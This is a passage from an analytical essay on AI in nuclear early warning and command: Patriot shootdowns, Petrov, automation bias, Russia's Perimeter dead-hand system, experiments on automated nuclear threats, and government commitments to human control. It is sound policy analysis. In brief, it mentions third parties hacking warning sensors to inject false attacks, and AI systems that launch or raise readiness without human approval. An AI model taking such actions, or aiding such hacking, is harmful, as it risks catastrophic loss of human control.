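The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because none of the nine Iraqi missiles it engaged caused damage or deaths. But its operating rules were designed for heavy missile attacks, and coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. That created millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a tiny error rate could produce a tragedy, which is the same base-rate problem that missile warning faces.

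Hawley warns against blaming the crews too much. Earlier tests had shown that the system could misclassify aircraft, but this information never reached operator training. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) puts more weight on procurement officials' and contractors' decisions about software. The two explanations are compatible, since the builders could have prevented the software's error and the Army had not prepared its crews to catch it.

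The cadets' results and the Patriot cases are less contradictory than they seem. Training can teach people to question a machine, but the Patriot crews had been trained to trust theirs.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force tightened control further by requiring specific approval for every Patriot launch. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for anyone to get approval. The rule did no harm only because Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

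### What Petrov's judgement proves

The best-known argument for human judgement is Stanislav Petrov's decision in September 1983 to treat a satellite warning of five American missiles as false. He met all four conditions. He saw the warning, had a few minutes, had information the computer lacked, and felt able to disagree with it.

The tension at the time makes Petrov's decision more impressive. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* recounts that the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and was on alert for retaliation. An officer looking for signs of an American attack could have believed the warning.

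His decision shows that a person can catch an error that a machine reports with high certainty, but not how often people would. Even if only one officer in 20 would have dismissed the warning, there was a 5% chance that such an officer would be on duty. By the 95% standard used earlier for clean tests, one success therefore rules out only success rates below 5%.

Petrov's response to one false alarm cannot show whether he had good judgement or a habit of dismissing alarms. An officer who rejected every warning would have made the same decision. To tell the difference, historians would need to know how Petrov would have responded to a real attack. Part of his reasoning, that nobody would start a war with only five missiles, could have been wrong if the United States had begun with a small strike on Soviet leaders.

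People can also reject a machine's correct output. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, wrongly rejected this identification. Ding again emphasises how the software was developed, so the crew may not bear all the blame.

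Evaluating a human check means comparing the errors people remove with the errors they add. Petrov's case is an example of the first and *Vincennes* of the second. Famous cases don't show which kind is more common, because nobody records the thousands of routine decisions in which an operator agreed with a machine and both were right, or both were wrong without consequences.

### Too many alarms

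Besides automation bias, operators may develop alarm fatigue, where they see so many false alarms that they stop taking any of them seriously. Space Force operators would be at risk of this, with 1,200 false tracks for each real event.

Robert Riggs, a television reporter who was with one Patriot battery in 2003, described crews seeing "spurious targets" that sometimes did not exist at all. His account in *Patriot = H.A.L.?* (2004) describes operators wondering whether a target was real or existed only in the computer. Crews still fired on two friendly aircraft. They needed time and information to resolve their doubts, and the British inquiry found that training for the battery that fired on the Tornado had not focused on identifying false alarms.

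A good filter could help by leaving people less to check. Agahi argues that the false-track software could let operators rule out false alarms and concentrate on credible threats. The Microsoft trial supports this. Analysts who saw the AI's verdicts spent 53% more time on malicious emails. Bono calculated that hiding the emails the software had cleared would let analysts find up to 6.5 times as many threats per minute, with about 83% of that gain coming from having fewer emails to examine.

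That figure assumes that the software makes no mistakes. When its accuracy was set at 80%, analysts still found about five times as many threats per minute. But they and the software together found 70% of all threats, compared with 79% for people working alone. The trial was too small to tell whether that drop was real. In missile warning, a filter could likewise help analysts find more threats per minute while causing more missiles to be missed.

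A filter may also fail to prevent alarm fatigue. If it removed 80% of false tracks, an operator who dismissed all the rest would still be right 99.6% of the time. Longer gaps between tracks could leave operators bored rather than overloaded. Major General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley's laboratory to study the Patriot accidents, described the problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect people to stay fully alert under such conditions.

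### Losing the skill to disagree

A person may have the time, data and authority to overrule software but have lost the skill. According to an Army briefing on the 2003 shootdowns, Patriot officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of all the aircraft around them had "atrophied" (Government Executive, *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003).

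A track filter could cause a similar loss. If it removed 80% of false tracks, operators would get only a fifth as much practice at recognising them. The remaining false tracks would probably be harder to recognise, which might maintain some skills, but new operators would never learn what the ordinary ones look like. After several years, there might be few people on a shift who had worked without the filter. If it then failed during a crisis, most of the shift could be facing the full flow of tracks for the first time.

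Simulators can help, but Hawley notes that the extreme situations where people most need to intervene are also the hardest to simulate. After 2003, the Army added cases like the shootdowns to its training and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. Crews still made similar mistakes in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script. Hawley adds that the Army moves people out of these jobs before they become truly proficient.

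A warning centre could have crews regularly work through recorded tracks, first with the classifier switched off and then with deliberate errors in its labels. This would give them practice at finding missiles themselves and at disagreeing with the software. It would also measure the crews' error rate, which no public source provides. The exercises would need separate equipment, because test data in the live system caused the 1979 false alarm.

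### Who gets the minutes saved?

Supporters of AI in early warning often argue that faster processing would give leaders more time to decide. In Blair's timetable, the warning teams' step takes three minutes. If software made that step instantaneous and every later step before the briefing started three minutes earlier, the president could begin deliberating at minute 7 instead of minute 10, and would have about ten minutes to decide instead of seven.

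Faster work at this stage could save at most three minutes. The president would get that extra time at the start, when the only evidence came from infrared satellites, because radars would still not detect the missile until it rose above their horizon at minutes 10 to 15. The warning teams would also lose the three minutes they now use to look for mistakes. If they kept that time to check the software's output, the president would gain no time.

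Experience in conventional war suggests that when AI saves time, organisations often cut staff or do more instead of deliberating longer. Kahn and colleagues describe how an American corps used Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system, to match the performance of a targeting operation from the 2003 Iraq war with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. In the 2026 war with Iran, Maven reportedly brought information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, which helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time. A former senior military official told Washington Technology that demand for new targets grows as a conflict continues.

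Nuclear warning is different because a warning centre has no list of targets to get through and the president has good reason to want more time. But the time saved could disappear if commanders set a shorter deadline for reports or added more data to each briefing. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns that AI could shorten decision times until people have to rely on AI to keep up.

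A government that wants people to use the minutes saved by faster software would have to reserve that time in its procedures. For example, it could keep the three-minute reporting deadline and require crews to spend the time saved comparing the raw data with the classifier's label. Giving the president much more time would take a change of policy, such as Winnefeld's proposal for a delayed strike that the president could cancel. That could postpone the irreversible step until after the first warheads were due to land, which faster processing cannot do.

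## How rivals respond to automated warning

A country's rivals plan around what they think its warning system can do. Supporters of AI in early warning argue that better systems make war less likely. Fewer false alarms would mean fewer chances to start a war by mistake. A rival would have less reason to launch an attack it expected the other side to detect, and leaders who trusted their sensors would feel less pressure to fire early. These effects are plausible, but they depend on how governments behave once they have the better system.

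### Fewer false alarms, more trust

The risk of a mistaken launch depends on how often serious false alarms occur and how likely leaders are to act on one. *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* (Podvig, 2006) argued that an upgrade can make false alarms rarer and still raise the overall risk. Operators regard the American system as highly reliable, so they might not question a false warning that looked credible. Russia's system had decayed after 1991, and Podvig thought it was probably good that its operators distrusted it.

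Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has one serious false alarm every two years and its leaders have a 1 in 1,000 chance of firing in response to each one. It would launch by mistake once in 2,000 years on average. New software then cuts false alarms by 80%, to one every ten years. If leaders trust the new system more and their chance of firing rises to 1 in 100, the country would launch by mistake once in 1,000 years on average, twice as often as before.

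Some of that extra trust would be reasonable. When attacks are rare, an 80% cut in false alarms makes each alarm about five times as likely to be real. But if leaders also became five times as likely to fire in response to an alarm, the risk of launching on a false alarm would return to its original level.

A more reliable alarm could raise the risk of firing on a false alarm if the president has a fixed standard of proof. In the earlier example, where the prior chance of attack was 1 in 1,000, the same cut raised the chance that an alarm was real from 50% to 83%. A president who would fire only when at least 75% sure would never have fired on the old alarm, but would fire on the new one and be wrong about one time in six. A president who had ruled out firing on warning would get the benefit of the better alarm without this added risk.

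The effect on safety therefore depends on launch policy as well as software. The United States says it does not rely on launch under attack, but Podvig notes that leaders could reverse such a policy immediately if the system showed a large attack. He thought a one-time repair would be especially dangerous because operators could not adjust their confidence through experience. Regular software deliveries like FORGE's give operators more chance to adjust, though each new version makes the system's past performance a little less relevant.

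### China's new sensors

China's early warning has recently become much better. Logan and Saunders, in *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, conclude that China has everything it needs to launch on warning in a rudimentary way, including the sensors, forces on alert and a fast enough command system. Erickson (2025), summarising a Pentagon report, writes that Chinese satellites can reportedly detect a missile about 90 seconds after launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. Those times are close to Blair's estimates for the United States. The Pentagon also believes China has probably loaded missiles into more than 100 of its silos.

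These sensors should make a surprise attack on China less attractive, as supporters of better warning would expect. They also let China fire on a false alarm, which it could not do before. China may have built the sensors because it already wanted the option to fire on warning, in which case they did not cause that change.

Richter and Tom add that Chinese optimism about AI's ability to tell real alarms from false ones undermines any practice of waiting for two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack. Michael Horowitz argues more broadly in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that governments' beliefs about technological progress affect the risks they will take in using AI in the nuclear domain.

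### Time pressure that software cannot remove

Podvig calculated that in most scenarios the United States would have confirmation from both satellites and radar 20 to 25 minutes before the first impact. Russia might detect nothing until about 20 minutes before impact, and might not have confirmation until 15 to 17 minutes before, or even 10. Russia has less time because American submarines can fire from close to its territory and its radars are nearer to the targets they protect. Russia has added radars and satellites since 2006, but software cannot increase a missile's flight time.

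According to Podvig, Soviet planners apparently assumed that an attack would come only in a crisis, when they would have time to disperse mobile missiles and move leaders to bunkers. In peacetime, Russian forces could not rely on warning to launch.

Supporters of better warning argue that it would help in a crisis by assuring leaders that no attack was under way. Podvig answers that missing information does little harm if the command system was never designed to depend on it. He also thinks leaders may be more willing to enter a crisis if they believe good sensors will help them manage it. This claim is hard to test because governments enter crises for many reasons.

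He would rather keep missiles off alert most of the time and not reveal when. While they were off alert, a false alarm could not cause an immediate launch, and an attacker could never be sure of finding them unready. The plan would also remove the option to launch under attack most of the time, which neither country's military has wanted to give up.

### Software a rival cannot inspect

A satellite photograph can show a rival a new radar, but not whether the radar's software hides doubtful tracks or only labels them. The rival might fear that the software is unreliable and could start a war by mistake, or that it works so well that the other side will take more risks. Either fear would give it a reason to keep its forces at higher readiness.

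A 2020 commentary in C4ISRNET shows how little outsiders know about the use of AI in American NC3. Analysts had identified 99 of the systems in NC3 and judged about 39% of them plausible candidates for deep learning. The commentary applied that share to a high estimate of 240 systems in total and concluded that at least 93 could use it. But none of the designers had said they intended to use it. A foreign intelligence service could do the same calculation and prepare for 93 AI systems that did not exist.

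American officials face the same problem with China. The Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026) reports that uncertainty about China's growing arsenal has led some of them to assume the worst, including that China has abandoned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. According to the study, this is possible but not necessarily the most likely explanation.

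A rival allowed to inspect the software could use what it learned to design signals that fool the classifier. Sharing the output has problems too. In 1998 the United States and Russia agreed to create a centre in Moscow for exchanging warning data, but they had not carried out the agreement when Podvig wrote. He warned that if one side detected an attack that the other did not report, the exchange could create a misunderstanding instead of preventing one.

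A government's own software can also make a rival look more threatening. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that assessed the risk of an American first strike. Officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm their fears. Its biased results contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during the NATO exercise Able Archer. A more accurate program would also have produced biased results from the same data.

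### Could a third party start the war?

In a catalytic nuclear war, a third party provokes two nuclear powers into fighting each other. During the Cold War, the main fear was that a small or new nuclear state would do this deliberately to the United States and the Soviet Union. It never happened, but Johnson argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* (2021) that new technology is making it more plausible.

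His example is a false 2016 news story that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister responded on Twitter by reminding Israel that Pakistan also had nuclear weapons. Israel's defence ministry then said the story was fictitious.

Johnson also suggests that a third party could use AI to help hack early-warning satellites and radars. He concedes that this would probably be beyond less sophisticated groups, but expects AI to make it easier. The attacker would have to make a false attack appear on two kinds of sensor, or insert it further along the warning chain, as happened by accident with the test data in 1979. The false attack would also have to seem to come from the right country.

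It may be easier to influence what people expect. If a forged story had already led officials to overestimate the chance of attack, they would give an ordinary false alarm far too much weight. However, the forger would need a serious false alarm to occur while officials still believed the story. A forged story in 2016 led only to a tweet and a denial.

Schwartz and Horowitz cite some experimental evidence about hacking between rivals, from war games by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer with military officers, officials and academics. Many players who could exploit a weakness in their opponent's nuclear command system did so, and in one scenario between 11% and 21% of the groups with this ability launched a nuclear attack. The games had no third party, but they suggest that a government that found an intruder in its warning system would have reason to suspect its main rival, even if someone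 else was responsible.

### Scharre and Depp's middle position

Lin (2025) reports in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that published opinion on AI in nuclear weapons systems is mostly negative. His survey was rough. It used a chatbot search that left out articles by the US military or describing its views, which may be more favourable.

Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, argue that AI could strengthen deterrence by improving warning and making a country's ability to retaliate more resilient. To get these benefits, they say, designers should use machines for speed and precision and rely on people for context. They fear that without agreed limits there will be "creeping automation", in which states gradually hand more of the process to machines.

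Some of the most useful suggestions concern small design choices, such as how an algorithm labels what it detects. If it detects signs that a missile is being fueled, the label could be "fueling" or "preparing to launch". "Fueling" describes what the algorithm detected and might lead an analyst to look for more information, while "preparing to launch" is a conclusion that may be wrong.

They also ask whether the United States should require two independent AI systems, with different algorithms and training data, to guard against deception and errors. This would help against faults that only one system has. But as Butler and Finelli found with ordinary software, separately built programs can fail on the same difficult case, and both AI systems would lack data from a real nuclear attack.

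In their June 2026 update, Scharre and Depp reported that nuclear states had made modest progress towards agreement on human control, but that much work remained. In their 2024 article, they firmly rejected an automated "dead hand" system that could retaliate after an attack had killed a country's leaders.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built such a system, called Perimeter. *Russia’s Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) helped bring it to public attention. Blair wrote that Soviet engineers devised it in the 1970s, and that US intelligence tracked a test on 13 November 1984 without recognising its purpose. The test involved two long-range missiles fired 40 minutes apart.

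Most of what is publicly known comes from journalists, former officials and outside analysts. Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia’s Scariest Doomsday Weapon* quotes the journalist David Hoffman's account of three conditions for a launch. Senior leaders had to have given permission in advance, seismic sensors had to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and all communications with the leadership had to be lost. Officers in a deep bunker could then launch command rockets, which would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to nuclear missiles in their silos. Other accounts add radiation and air-pressure sensors.

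Blair described the launch as automatic, but in later accounts a duty officer takes the final step. Both could be partly right if an officer had to launch the command rockets, whose signal then launched the missiles without further human action.

Unlike a system that fires on warning, Perimeter used sensors to detect nuclear explosions, not approaching missiles, so the false satellite warning of 1983 would not have met its conditions. Depp and Scharre write that the system was designed to let Soviet leaders take more time over a warning, since they knew retaliation would follow even if they died.

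Perimeter's secrecy fits this purpose better than deterrence. In an interview carried by KPBS (2009), the journalist Nicholas Thompson said that nobody had told George Shultz about the system, which entered service while he was US secretary of state. A system meant mainly to deter the United States would have worked better if American leaders had known about it.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says Perimeter had various safeguards but warns that it could turn a single accident into a nuclear holocaust. If a nuclear weapon exploded by accident near Moscow during a crisis, it could shake the ground, release radiation and cut communications at once. That one accident could therefore meet several conditions that looked like independent checks. RAND lists a false indication of attack from the system among three scenarios for an inadvertent nuclear launch.

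Russian officials described Perimeter as "combat ready" in 2011 and said in 2018 that it had been "improved", without making clear how. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reports that Russian missiles at Yurya carry back-up launch-code transmitters instead of nuclear warheads. This suggests that Russia still has command rockets, but does not show whether Perimeter's sensors still work or whether Russia has added AI to the system.

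### Experiments on automated threats

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, describe Perimeter as defensive, but worry that a state could also use automation to back up an aggressive threat. Automating a nuclear threat could make it more believable, because fear of the consequences would not stop a computer from carrying it out. The game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses, works similarly. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel leaves the other to choose between swerving and crashing.

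*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports three experiments that tested this idea. Participants in Britain read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. In this scenario, Vladimir Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his troops there. In one version, people kept control of the decision to launch. In the other, AI would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Both versions said British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

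The table shows how answers changed when the threat was automated.

| | Public, September 2023 (800 people) | Public, February 2024 (about 1,060) | Members of Parliament, October 2024 (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO acted | Up 12.3 percentage points | Up | No clear change, about 39% either way |
| Willingness to back down | Up; 20% strongly opposed defying the threat, against 10.9% | No clear change | Up; support for defying the threat fell about 9 points |
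| Expected chance of accidental nuclear use | Up more than 13 points | Up | No clear change |

The first survey stated outright that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The researchers dropped that sentence from the later two, in case it had exaggerated the effect. Each member of the public saw only one of the two versions, but there were so few MPs that each saw both, in random order.

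Automating the nuclear threat affected MPs less than making it explicit. They had also read a vaguer warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear weapons. Compared with that warning, an explicit nuclear threat raised their opposition to defying him by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale, and automating the threat raised it by a further 0.18.

Oddly, automation made MPs more willing to back down without making them think nuclear use was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less certain of their estimates when a computer was in control, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The experiment did not test either explanation. Their summary in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* simplifies these results by saying that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down.

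The surveys are better evidence of how people react to an automated threat than of what a prime minister would do. Few MPs are nuclear experts, and their answers had no consequences. A prime minister would have military advisers, secret intelligence, allies to consult and perhaps a way to negotiate. Participants were also told that the system was real and switched on. In a real crisis, a rival could be bluffing, and nobody outside could inspect the software to find out.

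The experiments also did not test whether Putin or any other leader would want such a system. Leaders value their control, and the weak results among MPs suggest that leaders might gain little by giving it up.

### If warning data could launch the missiles

The American analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argue that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles leave leaders so little time to respond that the United States may need a "dead hand", an automated response system based on AI. An enemy would have less reason to try to kill the president if doing so could not prevent retaliation.

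The argument is strongest for a country whose weapons or command system might not survive a first strike, and weaker for the United States, which has submarines at sea. Depp and Scharre say the safer answer to new threats is to strengthen the forces and communications needed to retaliate.

Automatic launch is dangerous because it can turn a component's mistake into a nuclear attack. American officials held threat assessment conferences over four events in 1979 and 1980, none of which was an attack. A system set to launch at that level of alarm would have launched all four times.

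Designers could set a much stricter trigger, but that would raise the chance of failing to respond to a real attack. Waiting for nuclear explosions, as Perimeter did, would avoid launches caused by false missile tracks, but any missiles destroyed by the first explosions would be lost. The threat in the British experiments used a far looser trigger. Strike aircraft also fly on exercises and patrols, so software would have to judge whether a flight was part of an attack.

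An override would let someone stop a mistaken launch, but only if they had the time and information to recognise the mistake. It would also weaken the threat, because a rival could hope that someone would use it. Removing the override would make the threat more credible but leave no one able to stop a mistaken launch.

The danger would grow if two rivals both built systems that launch missiles automatically on warning, because a mistake by either system could start a war. One country's false alarm would launch real missiles at the other, whose software would then correctly report an attack.

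## Commitments to human control and what they leave out

Governments have mostly responded to fears of automatic launch by promising that people will stay in control. Most of these promises concern the decision to use nuclear weapons, which comes at the end of the warning chain. A component that sorts tracks operates much earlier, so whether a promise covers it depends on the exact wording.

### What governments have promised

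In 2022 France, Britain and the United States submitted a joint paper to the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan points out that the paper does not mention AI. This is an advantage, because the promise applies to any machine, so nobody has to agree on which programs count as AI.

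The word "informing" makes this one of the broadest national commitments. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States used nearly the same wording and promised to keep a human in the loop. Britain also made a narrower promise in its 2022 policy on military AI, to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control at all times, whatever AI its strategic systems used. A prime minister who made the final decision based on heavily automated warnings would still keep that promise.

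The broad formula has had mixed success elsewhere. According to Shanahan, the US State Department included it in the original draft of a political declaration on military AI, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons. Saltini found similar language in the non-binding *Blueprint for Action* from the 2024 international summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM).

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Unlike the 2022 paper, this was a commitment between rivals, but it left out the paper's reference to "informing" such decisions. Shanahan describes it as an agreement that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a launch, which is a generous reading because the statement mentions only the decision.

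The meaning of "decision" also depends on who defines it. Shanahan lists five functions of nuclear command in American doctrine: force management, planning, situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction. Decision-making includes the assessment and consultation that come before an order, so an American lawyer could argue that the statement with China covers software used during a threat conference. A track classifier, however, belongs under situation monitoring, a separate function. The statement does not commit China to the American definitions.

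In December 2024, Congress made it US policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, under section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025. The provision specifically covers how weapons systems function, how crews validate messages from their commanders, and the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action. "Positive" means that someone has to do something, such as turn a key, before a weapon fires, and that a lack of objection is not enough.

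The clause on messages covers software that checks whether an order is genuine, a narrow component that the US–China statement does not cover. The examples do not include early warning, though, and a policy statement does not set an error rate for engineers to meet.

In March 2025 General Cotton told a Senate subcommittee that Strategic Command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", and that AI would remain subordinate to human authority and accountability. The command's 2025 wording also retained the commitment to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions. Accountability is a weaker safeguard than involvement, because a commander can be accountable for a warning centre's mistakes without seeing the track that its software rejected.

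Russia had made no similar statement when Saltini wrote in February 2025, although she reports a consensus among Russian experts that human judgement should and will remain central.

### The General Assembly's resolution

In the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), adopted on 1 December 2025 as resolution 80/23, member states demanded "human control and oversight" of the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, whether or not those systems use AI. Mexico proposed the resolution, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The demand is not legally binding, because the Assembly can only make recommendations on such matters.

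The resolution goes further than the national promises because it applies to whole systems. Its preamble warns of "induced distortions in decision-making environments" and of flawed or misleading outputs, which are harms a bad filter could cause. But a preamble requires nothing, and the paragraphs that make requests don't define control or oversight or use the words "early warning". The American definition of NC3 includes the sensors, but another government could argue that software at a satellite ground station is a separate system.

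The Assembly urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that their systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. On a narrow reading, this means that software must not order a launch. Taken literally, it might also cover software that passes a warning upwards when the data cross a preset threshold, since the warning starts the process that ends with the president choosing. American software reportedly already passes on warnings in this way.

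The Assembly's disarmament committee approved the text on 6 November by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions (Klare 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The final vote was 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, reports that all the nuclear-weapon states abstained or voted against the resolution. Its preamble quotes promises made by four of those states, the United States, China, France and Britain.

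The best-documented objection came from the United States, but it was to a broader resolution on military AI that the committee approved the same day. Klare quotes the US delegation's warning against "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The same view may well explain the US vote on the nuclear text.

It does not explain the votes of China, France and Britain. The United Nations record of the broader resolution lists five countries against and five abstaining, but not these three. Their reluctance seems to be about nuclear weapons specifically. The nuclear resolution repeatedly describes human control as a measure "pending the total elimination" of nuclear weapons and adds that reducing risk is no substitute for disarmament. A government that plans to keep its arsenal could dislike that language whatever it thinks of AI, though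 this is an inference from the wording.

In *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), the Indian think tank ORF judges the resolution a cautious move towards lower risk, limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons.

### What happened in 2026

The NPT review conference ended in May without agreement. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes the deadlock to a dispute over Iran. InDepthNews (2026) reports that drafters had already deleted a passage on AI in nuclear command and control, and that only Russia had opposed the passage in earlier drafts.

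If that account is right, the other four nuclear powers in the treaty had let the passage stand only months after they declined to vote for the Assembly's resolution. A modest text on AI may therefore be easier to agree on than the vote suggests. But NPT conferences work by consensus, so one determined objector could block it.

In October the UN announced an initiative on military uses of AI, a subject much wider than nuclear command (ABC News, *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*, 2026). The Assembly had also put the nuclear question back on its agenda for the session that began in September.

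The clearest wording on early warning came from countries without nuclear weapons. On 4 December the parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons warned about AI in "nuclear command, control, communication and early warning systems" and called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. The treaty has 75 parties, and all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

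### Applying the texts to three components

The table applies these texts to a filter that hides tracks it classifies as false, a fusion tool that gives officers a single score for the likelihood of attack, and software that raises the readiness of bombers without anyone's approval. The answers are interpretations of the wording, since no court or inspector has ruled on it.

| Text | Filter that hides tracks | Fusion score | Automatic rise in readiness |
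|---|---|---|---|
| US–British–French paper, 2022 | Only if filtering is "critical to informing" a decision | Probably | Unclear, because nobody has yet decided on nuclear use |
| British AI policy, 2022 | No | No | Probably, if forces move without political approval |
| US–China statement, 2024 | No | Not on an ordinary reading | No |
| Section 1638, 2024 | Only as a "safeguard" in a general sense | Only as a "safeguard" in a general sense | Possibly, as part of how weapons systems function |
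| Strategic Command, 2025 | Only if filtering is "critical to informing" a decision | Probably | Probably, because the software would act without human authority |
| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | Yes, if warning software is part of nuclear command | Yes, on the same condition | Yes |
| Ban treaty declaration, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The filter is the hardest case. At the Space Force's published rates, a filter that removed 80% of false tracks would reject about 5,200 a month. A government could consider each rejection separately and say that none was "critical", because almost all would involve a fire, a reflection or some other harmless event. Rejecting a real missile would be critical, but nobody could identify that rejection in advance.

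The answer changes if "actions" refers to the filter's work as a whole. By the earlier estimate, a filter that discarded the satellite tracks of a real attack would delay the first warning by 9 to 14 minutes, so its work seems clearly critical to informing the president.

Even a commitment that covers the filter may require little human oversight. "Human control and involvement" could mean that an engineer chose the threshold, that a supervisor can switch the software off, or that an operator looks at every rejected track. Only the operator would have a chance to catch a missile that the filter wrongly rejected. A government could therefore meet the 2022 commitment, by its own reading, even if nobody reviews the tracks its filter rejects.

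The automatic rise in readiness falls into a different gap because it involves no decision to use a nuclear weapon. The US–China statement would not stop either country from installing software that raises readiness automatically, even though doing so could alarm a rival.

"Human control" can be interpreted loosely, even for launches. Because Perimeter needed the leaders' permission in advance, Russia could claim that people controlled the decision throughout. A defender of the automated threat in Schwartz and Horowitz's surveys could likewise say that a human had made the decision early and set the conditions. To exclude both arrangements, governments would have to specify that a person with authority over the weapons must decide after the warning arrives.

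### A moratorium with thresholds

The European Leadership Network, a think tank that works on European security, proposes going further. States would agree to a moratorium on the riskiest uses of AI in nuclear command and define thresholds of risk for what they could later allow. In a brief for the network, Saltini calls for such thresholds and asks the European Union to fund research to identify high-risk applications. She also wants the EU to raise the subject at REAIM summits and within the NPT.

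A moratorium could cover the track filter because it would apply whether or not the filter "decides" anything. Saltini assesses risk by the characteristics of the model, where states put it, and how much human control and redundancy surround it. A deep network that hides tracks with no second check would rate badly on all three, but the same network might be acceptable for training crews.

The thresholds are the difficult part. Suppose governments agreed that a warning system should falsely report a major attack less than once a century, and that 50 components could each cause such a report. If the risk were divided equally among them, each component would have to cause a false report less than once in 5,000 years. By the rule of three, testing alone would need to run for 15,000 years without a failure to show this.

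A moratorium that ended only when developers supplied such proof would in effect be permanent. To end it, governments would have to accept other evidence, such as an analysis of a simple design, or set thresholds for measures that testers can collect in months, such as the number of false tracks per real event. Governments would learn little from those figures about rare and disastrous errors.

States would also disagree about the starting point. A freeze on new uses would leave in place whatever machine learning FORGE already contains, and countries with less of it installed might see the freeze as a way to keep them behind. A ban that also covered existing software would require governments to define which software to remove. Engineers could apply a line between deep learning and rule-based programs, but a foreign government could not easily tell which side of it a component fell on.

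### Limits by function and a ban on advice

Other proposals would restrict what software does, whatever technique it uses. States could prohibit it from launching weapons or changing alert levels but still allow it for maintenance and training. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* quotes a declaration that goes further in legal form by calling for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command. A list of prohibited functions would be more precise than the word "reckless", which would need a definition before anyone could enforce the treaty.

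The list would still have to distinguish between specific functions, because a rule that permits "early warning" permits both software that labels a track on a screen and a filter that deletes the track. A more useful rule might prohibit software from removing a track from every screen unless a person or a separate sensor has checked it. An auditor could test compliance with a rule that narrow, but the checks would reduce the time that the filter saves.

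A ban on AI advice would stop software from recommending nuclear options to leaders or the officers who brief them. It would prevent AI advice that leaves out concessions, the problem seen in Payne's war games. Shanahan's milder proposal would have staff disclose their use of generative AI.

A ban on advice would not cover the track filter, which gives no advice. Its scope would also be hard to define, because a label such as "preparing to launch" or the order of a list of responses can have the same effect as advice without formally being advice. A strict ban might have to cover both, while a loose one would let developers avoid it by replacing a recommendation with a ranking.

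### What a ban could cost

Broad limits could remove tools that make nuclear war less likely. Shanahan says AI could help with early warning, arms-control verification and warhead safety. Some advocates of stricter rules partly agree. Karim (2026), in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*, reports that Braulio Fausto, a Mexican disarmament diplomat, acknowledged that AI might identify threats more accurately. His main worry was that its speed would leave people less time to deliberate and calm a crisis. The Assembly's resolution also encourages research on AI for verifying disarmament.

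Shanahan concludes that the risks of much faster nuclear decisions, or of less human involvement in launches, probably outweigh the benefits. That supports strict limits near the end of the chain, but it is a weaker argument against software that helps an operator find a faulty sensor.

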